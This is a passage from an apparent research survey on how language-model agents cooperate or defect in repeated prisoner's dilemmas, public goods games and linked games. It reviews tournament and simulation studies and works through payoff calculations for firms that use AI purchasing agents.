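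The second assumption is demanding because steady cooperation reveals little about which strategy the counterpart is playing. Suppose the list includes both always-cooperate and grim trigger. After fifty rounds of mutual cooperation, both fit the record perfectly, but the best reply is to defect against always-cooperate and to keep cooperating against grim trigger. An agent that draws a strategy from this list every round will eventually draw always-cooperate and defect. If the counterpart is playing grim trigger, it will then defect in every later round. Kang avoids this problem by verifying the assumption only for a short list that excludes strategies that are too hard to tell apart.

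Permanent defection is a Nash equilibrium, so it would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem therefore guarantees a stable outcome but not cooperation. It also sets no limit on how many rounds the agents need to reach that outcome, so a principal with a ten-week contract can't rely on the theorem.

Kang tested the procedure with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against copies of itself in five kinds of game. The results matched the theory's prediction that agents need to plan for the whole match to sustain cooperation that depends on later rounds. The model had no extra training, but it had a ready-made list of opponent strategies to choose from and software that simulated how well each possible reply would do. Models given only an ordinary prompt may not reason this way. The six models tested by Zheng and colleagues seemed to ignore the chance that the match continues, and an agent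 that does so can't correctly compare plans for the rest of the match.

### How reliable are these tests?

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, checked their earlier experiment against the raw transcripts and withdrew several of its conclusions. Seven models had played 1,855 games, including 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Many of the moves counted as defections were missing answers, which contributed to an apparent decline in cooperation to 76% during the match.

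The experiment limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. Kimi K2 Thinking often used them all on hidden reasoning before giving a move, and the software recorded each empty answer as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of its 1,920 moves. When Kimi did give a move, it cooperated about 95% of the time in the first two rounds and 89% in the last five. The false defections also lowered the ratings of the models that had played against it.

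This kind of error makes reasoning models in particular look uncooperative, because they write the most before answering. It may not have affected the studies that found less cooperation among reasoning models, but anyone comparing them with other models should check how many answers were empty or cut off.

The audit also found that the prompt gave the number of the current round but not the total, which was always 15. The first version of the paper had judged the models' play by backward induction, which makes cooperating in round 14 look like a mistake. Backward induction requires knowing which round is last, so Pechon-Elkins and Chun dropped the comparison.

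Other experiments also differ in what they tell the model:

| Experiment | What the model learns about length | Actual length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* | 10 rounds, and the current round's number | 10 rounds |
| *Playing Against the Machine* | An 80% chance of another round | Random |
| *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* | A good chance of another round | 30 rounds |
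| Pechon-Elkins and Chun | Only the current round's number | 15 rounds |

Theory gives a clear benchmark only for the first two. A "good chance" of another round could mean 60% or 95%. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the break-even share is 50% at the first probability and under 3% at the second, so two models may cooperate at different rates only because they interpreted the phrase differently.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that agents' cooperative intent can erode when they see more past rounds. In one of its examples, the model Llama 4 Scout cooperated whether it saw two rounds or 80, but its reasoning changed. It cited the risk of punishment in the next round when it saw two, whereas it summarised the whole relationship and named tit-for-tat when it saw 80.

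A further problem, as that remark suggests, is that models' training data probably includes accounts of Axelrod's tournaments. When GPT-5.2 chatted with people, 98% of its relevant statements set out a reciprocal or trigger rule. It may have worked the rule out from the payoffs, or recognised a textbook game and repeated the textbook advice. Calling the moves "blue" and "yellow" removes one clue to the game's identity, but payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are another. Familiarity does no harm if it leads an agent to play well, but an agent could play tit-for-tat in a test and fail to recognise a dispute about substandard sensors as the same kind of game. Researchers could check this by giving a model the same incentives twice, once as an abstract game and once as a purchasing task with unfamiliar numbers.

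Instructions can also determine the result. The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tells the model that it is a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy. Ng and Shen tell their agents that they have no loyalty to others and should maximise only their own total. Cooperation rates from experiments with such different instructions are not comparable, even if the model and payoffs are the same.

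Changes to a game's description that seem harmless can matter just as much. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described a bluffing game in three ways, with the same incentives each time. Claude Haiku bluffed about 59% of the time with each description, while GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time with the original and about 65% with the other two. Only the original used the word "bluff", and the others displayed the allowed moves more prominently, so it's unclear which difference mattered. The bluffing game was not a prisoner's dilemma, but descriptions had a similar effect in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, where Claude 3.5 cooperated in a one-round match 38% of the time with one description and 100% with the other.

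## Do language models that cooperate earn more than those that defect?

Language models that cooperate conditionally usually earn more than those that defect, as long as matches last several rounds and most counterparts retaliate against defection. If a match will probably end after one round, conditional cooperators earn less, and selection based on payoffs can eliminate them quickly. Many experiments report which model won or spread, but a difference of 1% or 2% in earnings can produce very different rankings, so a principal needs to know how much each agent earned.

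### Selection among models and classical strategies

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, by Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, describes tournaments in which language models competed with classical strategies and the agents that earned more gained copies. Each of the main tournaments started with 24 agents: two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google Gemini model, and ten programs, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a player that moves at random. In each of five phases, every agent played one match against every other agent, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models knew the chance that the match would end after each round, and were told to maximise their own total score.

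After each phase, Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied each type's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, so a type that scored 20% above average would grow by 44% before rounding. They then rounded the results to whole agents and kept the total at 24. Because of the rounding, a type with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain a third, or about 13% below average to lose one.

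They tested two pairs of models. These are the results for the newer pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini:

| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Model | Cooperation | Average score per move | Copies at start and in fifth phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 | Gemini | 85.2% | 2.793 | 2, 2 |
| 10% | 0.9 | OpenAI | 87.6% | 2.803 | 2, 3 |
| 25% | 0.75 | Gemini | 76.8% | 2.718 | 2, 2 |
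| 25% | 0.75 | OpenAI | 87.1% | 2.657 | 2, 2 |
| 75% | 0.25 | Gemini | 2.2% | 2.207 | 2, 16 |
| 75% | 0.25 | OpenAI | 95.7% | 2.171 | 2, 0 |

The first two values of δ are above both the grim-trigger threshold of 1/2 and the tit-for-tat threshold of 2/3, so cooperating with either strategy earns more points than defecting. The third value, 0.25, is well below both. At that value, an agent playing against tit-for-tat earns an average of 4 points per match if it always cooperates and 5.33 if it always defects. Gemini was therefore right to defect, while OpenAI's model was wrong to cooperate.

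In the two settings with longer matches, the models' scores differed by only 0.01 and 0.06 points a move. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, so another run could easily reverse the order. The older pair of models gives slightly stronger evidence for cooperation. When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each move, GPT-3.5 Turbo cooperated 81% of the time and averaged 2.67 points a move, while Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated 63% of the time and averaged 2.54.

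When each round had a 25% chance of being the last, no type gained or lost any copies in the tournament with the newer models. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that 25% is a balancing point between cooperative and exploitative strategies. A simpler explanation is that every type's score stayed within about 12% of the average, so rounding left the number of copies unchanged.

In the 75% setting, Gemini survived and OpenAI's model died out, although their average scores were nearly equal. Payne and Alloui-Cros point out that selection depended on beating the population average in each phase. The two averages also cover different phases. OpenAI's model was gone by the third phase, so its average comes from the first two, when there were still many cooperators. Most of the classical strategies open by cooperating, so in the first phase an agent that defected in the first round could expect about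 4 points and one that cooperated just over 2. By the fourth phase, only Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat were left. Both opened with defection, so nearly every move earned 1 point. Gemini's average includes these low-scoring later phases, so it understates how far ahead Gemini was when OpenAI's model was eliminated.

In one written explanation of its move, OpenAI's model mentioned the 75% chance that each round would be the last, but cooperated anyway to build trust in case the match continued. Gemini cooperated in one match after calculating that it would last four rounds on average, when the correct figure was 1.33. A principal could avoid such errors by having ordinary software calculate δ and the relevant threshold for the agent.

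In long matches, with a 10% chance of ending after each round, the two models came sixth and seventh on average score, while a simple program grew from two copies to seven. The program estimates whether its opponent is playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always-cooperate or always-defect, then plays the best reply to the most likely one. Gemini's occasional defections probably lost it the most points against grim trigger. It averaged 22 points a match against grim trigger and 38 against win-stay, lose-shift, although there were only 20 matches of each kind and some lasted much longer than others.

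A final tournament began with four copies each of Gemini, GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the estimating program and the random player, again with a 10% chance of ending. Gemini and the estimating program finished with six copies each, Claude with five, GPT-4o mini with three and the random player with none. Claude cooperated in 63% of the rounds after it was exploited, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini, so too much forgiveness probably doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini lost a copy. The number of copies measures relative success, but not how much any model earned. Developers have since replaced all the models in these tournaments.

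### What newer models earn with and without repetition

Tewolde and colleagues tested several more recent models and reported their payoffs. In their prisoner's dilemma, T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the chance of another round is 0.8 when the game repeats. The thresholds for grim trigger and tit-for-tat are both 1/2 with these payoffs, and the break-even share is 25%, so conditions favour cooperation. They compared a single round with four arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile:

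- **Repetition.** The same two players meet again, and each can see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but each player can see its new partner's recent record.
- **Mediation.** A player can hand its move to a mediator whose rule everyone knows. The mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone.
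- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a lone defector has to pay the other player 2 points, for example, defecting alone earns 1 and cooperating alone earns 2, so cooperation is better whatever the counterpart does.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which one to use. Each model played every other model and a copy of itself, with instructions to maximise its own points. These are the average payoffs per round in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection pays 1 and mutual cooperation pays 2:

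| Model | Single round | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.28 | 1.81 | 1.54 | 2.08 | 1.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.17 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.92 | 1.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 1.06 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 1.17 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 1.75 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.61 |
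| Qwen3-30B | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.72 |
| Average | 1.10 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Average after selection | 1.00 | 1.98 | Not calculated | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In single rounds, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time and earned 0.72, less than it would have by always defecting. The other models averaged more than 1 only because they could exploit GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini made the same mistake in the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, but GPT-5.2 did not make it in single rounds, so OpenAI's newer models may no longer have this weakness.

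All six models earned much more when they met the same partner repeatedly, with the average payoff rising by 61%. Each model also earned more than the 1.4 a round that a permanent defector would have averaged against tit-for-tat. The best earner was only 7% ahead of the worst, so a firm in this position would gain far more from arranging to deal with the same counterpart again than from switching to the best model.

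Tewolde and colleagues also rank the models with a *deviation rating*, which reflects how attractive each one would be to users who can switch between models. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o has the second-best rating although it earned the second-lowest average payoff. The rating may help predict which models users would choose, but it doesn't measure how much they would earn from a typical mix of counterparts.

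The last row of the table shows what happens when models that earn more become more common. Tewolde and colleagues gave each model an equal share of the population and calculated how the shares would change over 1,000 steps, using the payoffs already measured. The models didn't learn, so only the mix of counterparts changed. Without repetition or another arrangement, the average payoff fell to the level of mutual defection. With repetition, it rose almost to the level of mutual cooperation, because better partners became more common. Even GPT-4o would have earned 1.83 against the final population, up from 1.75, so a principal can gain when other people replace their agents.

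### Changing partners and writing contracts

Language models cooperated much less when their partners changed every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, models that played the same partner repeatedly earned 77% of the possible gain over mutual defection, while models that changed partners but could see each new partner's record earned only 41%. This fell to 36% when they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners. In theory this extra information should help, because it shows whether a past defection was a justified punishment.

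A record of cooperation also did surprisingly little to get other models to cooperate with an agent. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in their last round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with newcomers that had no record. A principal that gives up earnings so that its agent can treat one counterpart well therefore can't count on others to reward that conduct.

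Tewolde and colleagues also varied the probability of another round. As it rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the break-even share for repeated play with the same partner fell from 43% to 11%. The average payoff from repetition hardly changed. It was 1.86 at a probability of 0.7, 1.77 at 0.8 and 1.84 at 0.9. With reputation, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32, although a longer future should make a good record more valuable. Each combination of models played only three times, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

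Mediation and contracts did slightly better than repetition in the prisoner's dilemma, but the models had to understand more complicated rules. GPT-4o averaged only 1.31 with mediation. In its written reasoning, it sometimes correctly identified delegation as the best move but still chose at random to remain unpredictable.

Contracts can also move money from one principal to another. In a three-player public goods game, where each player earned 1 if nobody contributed and 1.5 if everybody did, contracts raised average earnings to 1.44. Yet Claude earned 0.85, less than if nobody had contributed, while Qwen earned 1.78. Claude's result varied greatly between runs, but it shows why a principal should check the terms its agent has agreed to as well as whether the agents cooperated.

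Results from the prisoner's dilemma may overstate how much repetition helps. Tewolde and colleagues also used a price-setting game in which two sellers each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower number earns 2 more than that number and the other earns 2 less, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. Repetition achieved only 36% of the possible gain in this game. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models do better in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or appears often in their training data. Business negotiations usually involve many possible prices, so the 36% figure may be a better guide to them.

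### Strategies that models write in advance

A principal can also ask a model to write a complete strategy before the match. Willis et al. (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, then had the strategies compete under payoff-based selection. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models.

Each model wrote 25 strategies of each kind in ordinary language and then turned them into computer programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Zúñiga Bolívar used three ways of asking for the strategies. One described the game openly, another disguised it as a situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third asked the model to criticise and rewrite its first attempt. These are the average payoffs per round for the open description, without errors:

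| Model | Aggressive against aggressive | Cooperative against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 2.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.23 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.99 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 3.00 |

This is the most direct evidence on what a principal should ask for, because the same model wrote both kinds of strategy and only the instruction differed. With all four models, the cooperative strategies earned at least as much as the aggressive ones against either kind of opponent, and far more against cooperative opponents. Averaged over all three kinds of opponent, the aggressive strategies earned between 7% and 55% less than the cooperative ones across the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

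The cooperative strategies did well because their cooperation depended on the opponent. Claude's strategies cooperated with each other 99% of the time but with aggressive opponents only 30% of the time.

However, in three of the twelve combinations, all with Google's models, aggressive strategies earned more than cooperative ones against aggressive opponents. Among the combinations that used a disguised description instead of an open one, the gap was largest with Gemini 3.1 Pro, where aggressive strategies earned 2.01 and cooperative ones 1.70. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a disguised description, they earned 1.29 and 0.99. In that case, if all opponents were either aggressive or cooperative, aggression would earn more once about 72% of them were aggressive.

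### Why the survivors may not be the best earners

Zúñiga Bolívar simulated selection in populations of twelve agents. At each step, a copy of one agent replaced another, and agents that earned more were more likely to be copied. Each of the 500 simulations per condition ran until all twelve agents had the same attitude.

| Starting population | Errors | Runs that ended with all agents aggressive |
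| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | None | 2% to 27% |
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 10% of moves flipped | 14% to 40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | None | 12% to 65% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 10% of moves flipped | 52% to 77% |

The ranges cover the twelve combinations of model and prompt. If all attitudes earned the same, each would win runs in proportion to its starting share, so aggression would win 33% of runs from an equal start and 67% when it started with a majority. Without errors, aggression won less often than that in every combination. From an equal start, cooperation won most often in ten of the twelve combinations, and neutral strategies won slightly more often than cooperation in the other two.

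Errors helped aggressive strategies in every combination, which is consistent with how errors hurt tit-for-tat. A principal whose agents work with unreliable records would therefore want to test strategies with errors before relying on payoffs measured without them.

Without errors, the aggressive strategies among the rewritten ones from Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned less than the cooperative ones against all three kinds of opponent. Even so, aggression took over in 59% of the runs where it started with a majority. Its average payoff was only 9% below that of cooperation, and in a population of twelve, chance often outweighs such a small disadvantage. A firm that looked only at the surviving strategies would probably conclude that aggression earned more.

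Zúñiga Bolívar warns that rewriting makes aggressive strategies more competitive, since it narrowed the payoff gap for all four models. But at least with Claude, the aggressive strategies caught up largely by becoming less aggressive. Their average payoff against each other rose from 1.00 to 2.43, which required them to cooperate in many rounds. The difference in cooperation rates between Claude's aggressive and cooperative strategies also shrank, from 56 percentage points to 16.

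The newer models' strategies resisted aggression better than those from the 2025 experiment in some conditions but not all, according to the figures that Zúñiga Bolívar reproduces. With the open description, an aggressive majority and no errors, aggression won 66% of runs with ChatGPT-4o but 22% with GPT-5.4 Mini, and 36% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 12% with Sonnet 4.6. With the other prompts, aggression sometimes won more runs than before, rising from 50% to 59% for Claude's rewritten strategies and from 35% to 46% for OpenAI's models with the disguised description. These differences may partly reflect programming ability, because the companies' own models turned the strategies into code. The results also depend on a single set of 25 strategies for each attitude and prompt.

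### Models against 240 classical strategies

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested models against a much larger field of 240 classical strategies. In some matches, both players knew there would be exactly 50 rounds, while others had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Each pair played 20 times with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

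Singh and colleagues conclude that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies, such as tit-for-tat. Their main evidence is that the models won many matches and increased their lead as play went on. But tit-for-tat never finishes ahead of an opponent, so the number of wins doesn't show whether the models would have earned their principals more than tit-for-tat.

The reported payoffs also don't show whether models that cooperate earn more. Singh and colleagues report a payoff of 4.25 and a cooperation rate of 81% for the models against opponents with a fixed strategy. But an agent that cooperates in 81% of rounds can earn at most 0.81 × 3 + 0.19 × 5, or about 3.4 points a round, even if its opponent always cooperates, so 4.25 can't be an average payoff per round in the game they describe.

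The models often settled into mutual cooperation with cooperative strategies and moved towards defection against those that defected a lot. When an opponent changed its strategy during a match, the best model took 3.7 rounds to adjust, compared with 5.4 for people. But only ten people took part, and the paper elsewhere describes the models as slower to adapt than people. Even if the models were faster, responding 1.7 rounds sooner to an opponent that had started defecting would save a principal less than 2 points.

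### Why the experiments give different answers

Much of the disagreement comes from match length. With the standard payoffs, a permanent defector averages 5 − 4δ per round against tit-for-tat, because it earns 5 once and 1 from then on. A cooperator averages 3. The table compares their earnings under each experiment's conditions, adjusted for the different payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues used.

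| Experiment | Average number of rounds | Defector's earnings as a share of a cooperator's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, 75% chance of ending | 1.3 | 133% |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, 25% chance of ending | 4 | 67% |
| Tewolde and colleagues, repetition | 5 | 70% |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, 10% chance of ending | About 10 | 47% |
| Singh and colleagues, random end | 20 | 40% |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | 1,000 | 33% |

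Defecting against tit-for-tat earns more than cooperating only in the first row, which is also where Gemini spread by defecting. In the last row, defecting gains so little in the first round that an aggressive strategy can do well only against opponents that keep cooperating after it defects.

Earnings also depend on the mix of opponents, since not all of them play tit-for-tat. Two of the ten classical strategies in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, one that plays at random and one that alternates between cooperation and defection, ignore the other player's moves. Defecting against them always earns more. This may be why Gemini, despite cooperating less, earned about 2% more than OpenAI's model when the chance of ending was 25%. Groups made up of language models contain fewer such opponents, and in the final tournament Gemini's cooperation rate rose to 93%.

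The prompt can change how much a model gains by cooperating, even if the model and the payoffs stay the same. In Zúñiga Bolívar's study, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned 55% less than its cooperative ones when the prompt described the game openly, but only 18% less when it disguised the game as a real-world situation. Instructions for a purchasing agent would probably look more like the disguised version, so it is safer to plan for the smaller difference.

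Finally, the experiments measure success in different ways. The scores per move from Payne and Alloui-Cros, the average payoffs from Tewolde and colleagues, and the payoffs between pairs of strategies from Zúñiga Bolívar measure what a principal would earn. The number of surviving copies, the share of simulations won, the deviation ratings and the number of matches won only show how agents compare with each other.

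For the two manufacturers, one point is worth €1,000 a week. By Payne and Alloui-Cros's figures, a firm that chose OpenAI's model over Gemini would have earned about €10 a week more when each round had a 10% chance of being the last, and about €60 a week less when that chance was 25%. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a cooperative strategy instead of an aggressive one would have earned the firm about €1,000 a week more against an equal mix of the three attitudes. But that last figure comes from 1,000-round matches, which would take two firms that trade weekly 19 years to complete.

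## What happens when an agent deals with many partners at once?

Having enough partners to complete 1,000 deals in a day doesn't necessarily give an agent a reason to cooperate. If it will never meet those partners again, it has no future deals with them to protect. When an agent makes several kinds of deal with one partner, linking them can support more cooperation than treating each separately. In a large group, an agent can't withhold cooperation from a free-rider without also hurting everyone else.

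### Many separate partners

Suppose a purchasing agent buys once from each of 1,000 suppliers, and the suppliers don't share information about the agent. No pair will meet again, so δ is 0 for every pair, and the agent has the same incentives in each purchase as it would if it made only one.

If the agent does return to its suppliers, δ depends on the time between purchases from the same supplier. Suppose the agent buys once a week and rotates among its suppliers, with the same 10% interest and 30% yearly chance of a break-up as before.

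| Suppliers in rotation | Each pair meets | δ | Break-even share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Every week | 0.991 | 0.4% |
| 4 | Every four weeks | 0.966 | 1.8% |
| 26 | Twice a year | 0.798 | 15% |
| 52 | Once a year | 0.636 | 40% |
| 104 | Every two years | 0.405 | None |

With 104 suppliers, δ is below the grim-trigger threshold of 1/2, so defecting earns more than cooperating even if every supplier plays grim trigger. A firm may still want many suppliers, for instance to protect itself if one goes bankrupt. But rotation lowers δ for the suppliers too, which gives them more reason to shade their own deliveries.

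An agent with both regular and occasional partners needs a separate δ for each. If its instructions contain only an average, it will be too trusting with occasional partners and too quick to give up on regular ones.

### Several kinds of deal with one partner

Suppose the two manufacturers swap parts and also repair each other's machines. The parts game has the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the repair game, skimping saves more money and a bad repair does more damage, so T is 6.5 and S is −1, while R and P are still 3 and 1. The firms deal rarely, so δ is only 0.6.

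| | Cooperate throughout | Defect now, then mutual defection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts alone | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Repairs alone | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Both, if defection in either ends both | 15.0 | 14.5 |

Under grim trigger, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.5 for parts and 3.5/5.5, or about 0.64, for repairs. If the agents treat the games separately, they can cooperate on parts but not on repairs, and each firm's discounted total is 7.5 + 2.5 = 10. If a defection in either game ends cooperation in both, an agent that defects does best to defect in both at once. It gains 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 now and loses 4 in each later round, so the agents can sustain cooperation in both games if δ is at least 5.5/9.5, or about 0.58. Each firm's discounted total is then 15.

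At δ = 0.6, the later loss from defecting in the parts game exceeds the immediate gain by enough to cover the shortfall in the repairs game, so linking the games supports cooperation in both. At δ = 0.55 the excess is too small, and defecting in both games would earn more than cooperating in both. Linking them would then also destroy the cooperation on parts that the firms could have had with separate games. Linking two identical games leaves the threshold unchanged, because it doubles both the gain from defecting and the later loss.

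Pooling can even sustain cooperation on a deal that happens only once. For two firms that trade weekly at δ = 0.991, future cooperation is worth over 200 points (€200,000) more than future defection. Neither firm would risk losing that by cheating on a single large order unless it gained at least as much from cheating.

Economists have studied pooling mainly among companies that compete in several markets, which they call *multimarket contact*. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, identify conditions under which it helps companies collude. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021), in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, report that most studies of real markets found that such contact raises prices. But they estimate that it could raise prices only slightly in the Israeli markets for packaged hummus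 and instant coffee, which the same two companies lead. One reason they suggest is that the companies lack matching advantages, which would mean one was stronger in hummus and the other in coffee.

Linking games can also help cooperation spread under payoff-based selection. Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, simulated populations of 50 players who played two donation games at the same time. Cooperating cost 1 in either game and gave the other player 5 in one game and 3 in the other. Everyone started as a defector. These are the cooperation rates that evolved:

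| Players can respond | Game with benefit 5 | Game with benefit 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only within the same game | 74% | 38% |
| Across both games | 87% | 64% |

A response deters defection if it makes the defector lose at least as much as it saved by defecting, which here is 1. When the games are separate, a player can forgive at most two thirds of defections in the low-benefit game. When they are linked, it can forgive all of them in that game if it responds by withholding cooperation in the other game a fifth of the time. Each time it does so, its partner loses 5, for an average loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1. Linking the games therefore allows more strategies to sustain full cooperation and makes those strategies harder to displace. In simulations by Donahue and colleagues, displacing one took about 1,000 random newcomers when the games were separate and more than 18,000 when they were linked.

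Agents can link games only if they know they are dealing with the same partner in both. A firm that uses one agent to buy parts and another to arrange repairs would need to let them share records. Linking also spreads the damage from errors. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, two grim-trigger agents playing one game make their first error after about 50 rounds on average. With two linked games, the first error comes after about 25 rounds and ends cooperation in both. The strategies that evolved in the simulations avoided this by sometimes forgiving defections.

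### Partners nobody can identify

Suppose partners change every week and nobody can tell who they are dealing with. The language models tested by Tewolde and colleagues cooperated less when partners changed, even though they could see each partner's record. Without records or names, a cheated firm can't find the firm that cheated it and can only punish whoever it meets next.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only its own experience. As Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16*, everyone cooperates until they see a defection in one of their own matches, and then defects against every later partner. Those partners start defecting too, so defection spreads and eventually reaches the original defector.

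Suppose four firms pair off at random each week, and firm A gives firm B slightly less than it promised. Both defect from then on. In the second week, A and B have a one-in-three chance of meeting again, which would delay the spread of defection. Otherwise they defect against the other two firms, and nobody cooperates from the third week onwards.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, firm A earns 2 more than if it had kept cooperating in each week that it meets a cooperator, and 2 less in each week that it meets a defector. Weighting these gains and losses by δ gives the condition 2δ² + 3δ ≥ 3, so cooperating is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.69. If firm A met the same grim-trigger partner every week, 0.5 would be enough. In a community of 100 firms, only about half of the others are defecting six weeks after the first defection, and the threshold rises to about 0.9.

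The arrangement is fragile because a single mistake can destroy cooperation for everyone. If 100 agents each have a 1% chance of making a mistake each week, they make one a week on average, so the collapse would probably begin in the first or second week.

A cheated firm may also prefer not to punish anyone. Suppose T were 3.5 instead of 5, and the firms were very patient. A cheated firm in a large community gains 0.5 by defecting against its next partner. But then four firms defect the following week instead of three, which brings the general breakdown forward by about 0.4 weeks and loses the firm about 1 point. It does better by continuing to cooperate, so the threat of punishment isn't credible. Kandori's version avoids this problem if a firm loses enough by cooperating with a defector, but Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the community grows.

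In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), Ellison makes the punishment milder. After each round, everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all ignore past defections and cooperate again. A cheated firm then loses less by punishing, because the breakdown it spreads won't last forever. If δ is high enough, the punishment still deters the first defection. Ellison also finds that contagious punishment can survive small amounts of noise.

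Pei points out that permanent defectors are a harder problem than occasional errors. A faulty or malicious agent that always defects will restart the breakdown after each amnesty. If the others suspect there are many such agents, they may have no reason to cooperate even right after an amnesty.

Contagion also works badly between buyers and sellers. A buyer who has received a bad part gains nothing by refusing to trust the next seller, who will probably deliver a good one. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) show that patient players in a large enough community can still cooperate in such games. But in Pei's outline of their solution, everyone follows a schedule with several phases and delays some punishments until a later phase. Agents from competing developers are unlikely to settle on such a schedule by themselves, so a system that identifies agents or tracks their reputations would probably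 be more practical.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested small open models in anonymous societies of five agents, all running the same model. Every pair played a match of exactly ten rounds, and then the process repeated. Agents saw unnamed records of earlier matches but couldn't tell whether they had met their current partner before. In some societies, two of the five had instructions to keep cooperating and respond only mildly to defections. The table shows how much this changed the other agents' cooperation rate.

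| Model | Reasoning model | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | +11.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Yes | +0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | No | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −11.5 |

Each of the other three agents played half its matches against the two committed cooperators and could have been responding to them within those ten rounds, so the increases don't show that cooperation spreads through an anonymous society. The decreases suggest that adding forgiving agents to a market could make it worse, though two small models are not much evidence.

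### Groups that share the result

Some dilemmas involve a whole group in every round. Willis and colleagues give the example of many AI assistants sharing an online service with limited capacity. If too many use it heavily, the service slows down for everyone.

In one version of the public goods game, each of n players either keeps 1 point or contributes it to a pot. The pot is multiplied by k = 2 and split equally among all the players. Everyone gets 2 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a contributor gets back only k/n of the point it put in.

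| Group size | Return on own contribution | Gain from keeping the point | Grim-trigger threshold | Chance of a round without errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 96% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 85% |
| 64 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 53% |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 8% |

The threshold applies when everybody stops contributing for good as soon as one player fails to contribute. It stays below 1/2 even in very large groups, so players don't need to be especially patient. The main difficulty is that a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. If each player has a 1% chance of failing to contribute by mistake, as in the last column, a group of 256 would probably break down in the first round.

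A more tolerant rule lets some players free-ride. When Willis and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 Mini for cooperative strategies, the most typical one contributed as long as at least half the group had contributed in the previous round. In a group of 64, 32 players could therefore free-ride indefinitely. Each free-rider would earn 2, while each contributor would earn 1, the same as if nobody contributed.

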